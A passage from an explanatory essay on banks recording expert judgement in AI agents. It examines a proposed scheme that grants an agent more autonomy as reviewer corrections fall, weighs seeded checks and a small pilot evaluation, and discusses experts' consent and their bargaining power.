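| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 80% → 80% | 80% → 27% |
| Corrections | 12 → 4 | 12 → 4 |
| Escaped errors | 3 → 1 | 3 → 11 |

In the right-hand column, the agent would be given more freedom even though nearly four times as many errors were getting past the reviewer. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement and planting known errors for them to find, which they call "periodic seeded checks". Out of 50 planted errors, the careful reviewer would catch about 40 and the careless one about 13. But the promotion formula doesn't include the results of these checks. A bank that adopted the scheme should make passing them a condition of promotion, and ignore the correction rate of any reviewer who fails.

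The formula has other gaps. An agent with no corrections in either window could never qualify, because its rate would not have fallen. With windows of 100, an agent whose true rate stayed at 5% would still appear to improve about 43% of the time by chance. The correction rate also means little at the top tier, where people look only at exceptions. If an agent erred in 20% of its work and a person read 5% of it, catching 80% of the errors there, corrections would amount to 0.8% of all outputs and the agent would look excellent. The organisation would have to keep reviewing a random sample to know when to demote the agent.

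Weber and Taneja tested only part of the system. They used one openly available body of professional material and 40 to 60 prompts for each condition. An AI judge scored the answers on six qualities, such as whether they reflected how the expert makes decisions. The average score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 when the agent was also given written descriptions of the expert's method and style. It fell to 0.930 when the topics changed, and a different way of combining answers restored it. Because the expert had helped to define the six qualities, a higher score may mainly reflect how well the agent followed its description. The pilot did not test whether people promoted agents at the right time or whether seeded checks kept reviewers alert.

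Weber and Taneja also want the organisation to establish a lawful basis for the observation, and the rights of everyone observed, before the agent starts observing. Meta, by contrast, made recording compulsory at first and promised a choice only after the leak. Voluntary paid work has lasted best of the arrangements firms have tried, although its terms give the experts little security. Some firms remove confidential details from files, but nobody seems to have published how often this process misses some.

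### When experts would rather not share

A credit officer who is about to retire may be the only person who knows why the bank stopped lending to a certain group of companies. Without a record, her successor may have to relearn the reason when a borrower defaults. The bank has a real need for that record, and the borrowers and junior colleagues who would benefit from her knowledge have a real interest in it too.

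A mid-career officer has more to lose. *The Redundant Expert* (2026), from the independent blog SmarterArticles, argues that professionals were safe from automation because most of their judgement existed only in their heads, and that they are now giving up that protection by selling their judgement by the hour. If recording the officer's methods raised her chance of losing her job by ten percentage points, and losing it would cost her $300,000, she would need to be paid at least $30,000 to break even. A bank that only asks her to "share best practice" will probably get the same kind of tidy, incomplete reasons that experts gave the builders of expert systems.

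Under the codifier's curse, she gains little by refusing to record general skills, such as spotting one-off income, because an officer elsewhere can supply similar judgements. But nobody else can sell what she knows about this bank's customers, so she has the most bargaining power over the knowledge the bank most needs to keep. The bank therefore has good reason to offer something in return. It could pay for her time, state in writing what the record is for, let her correct rules based on her reasoning, and promise not to use the record to cut her post.

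No published trial appears to show which of these offers works. The promise about her job probably matters most to her but is the hardest to enforce, since a bank can always find another reason to make her redundant. The bank can avoid this problem by interviewing her just before she leaves, when she no longer fears for her job. But a few weeks of interviews will capture only the cases she happens to remember, and after she leaves she can't tell the bank when a rule based on her judgement has stopped being true.
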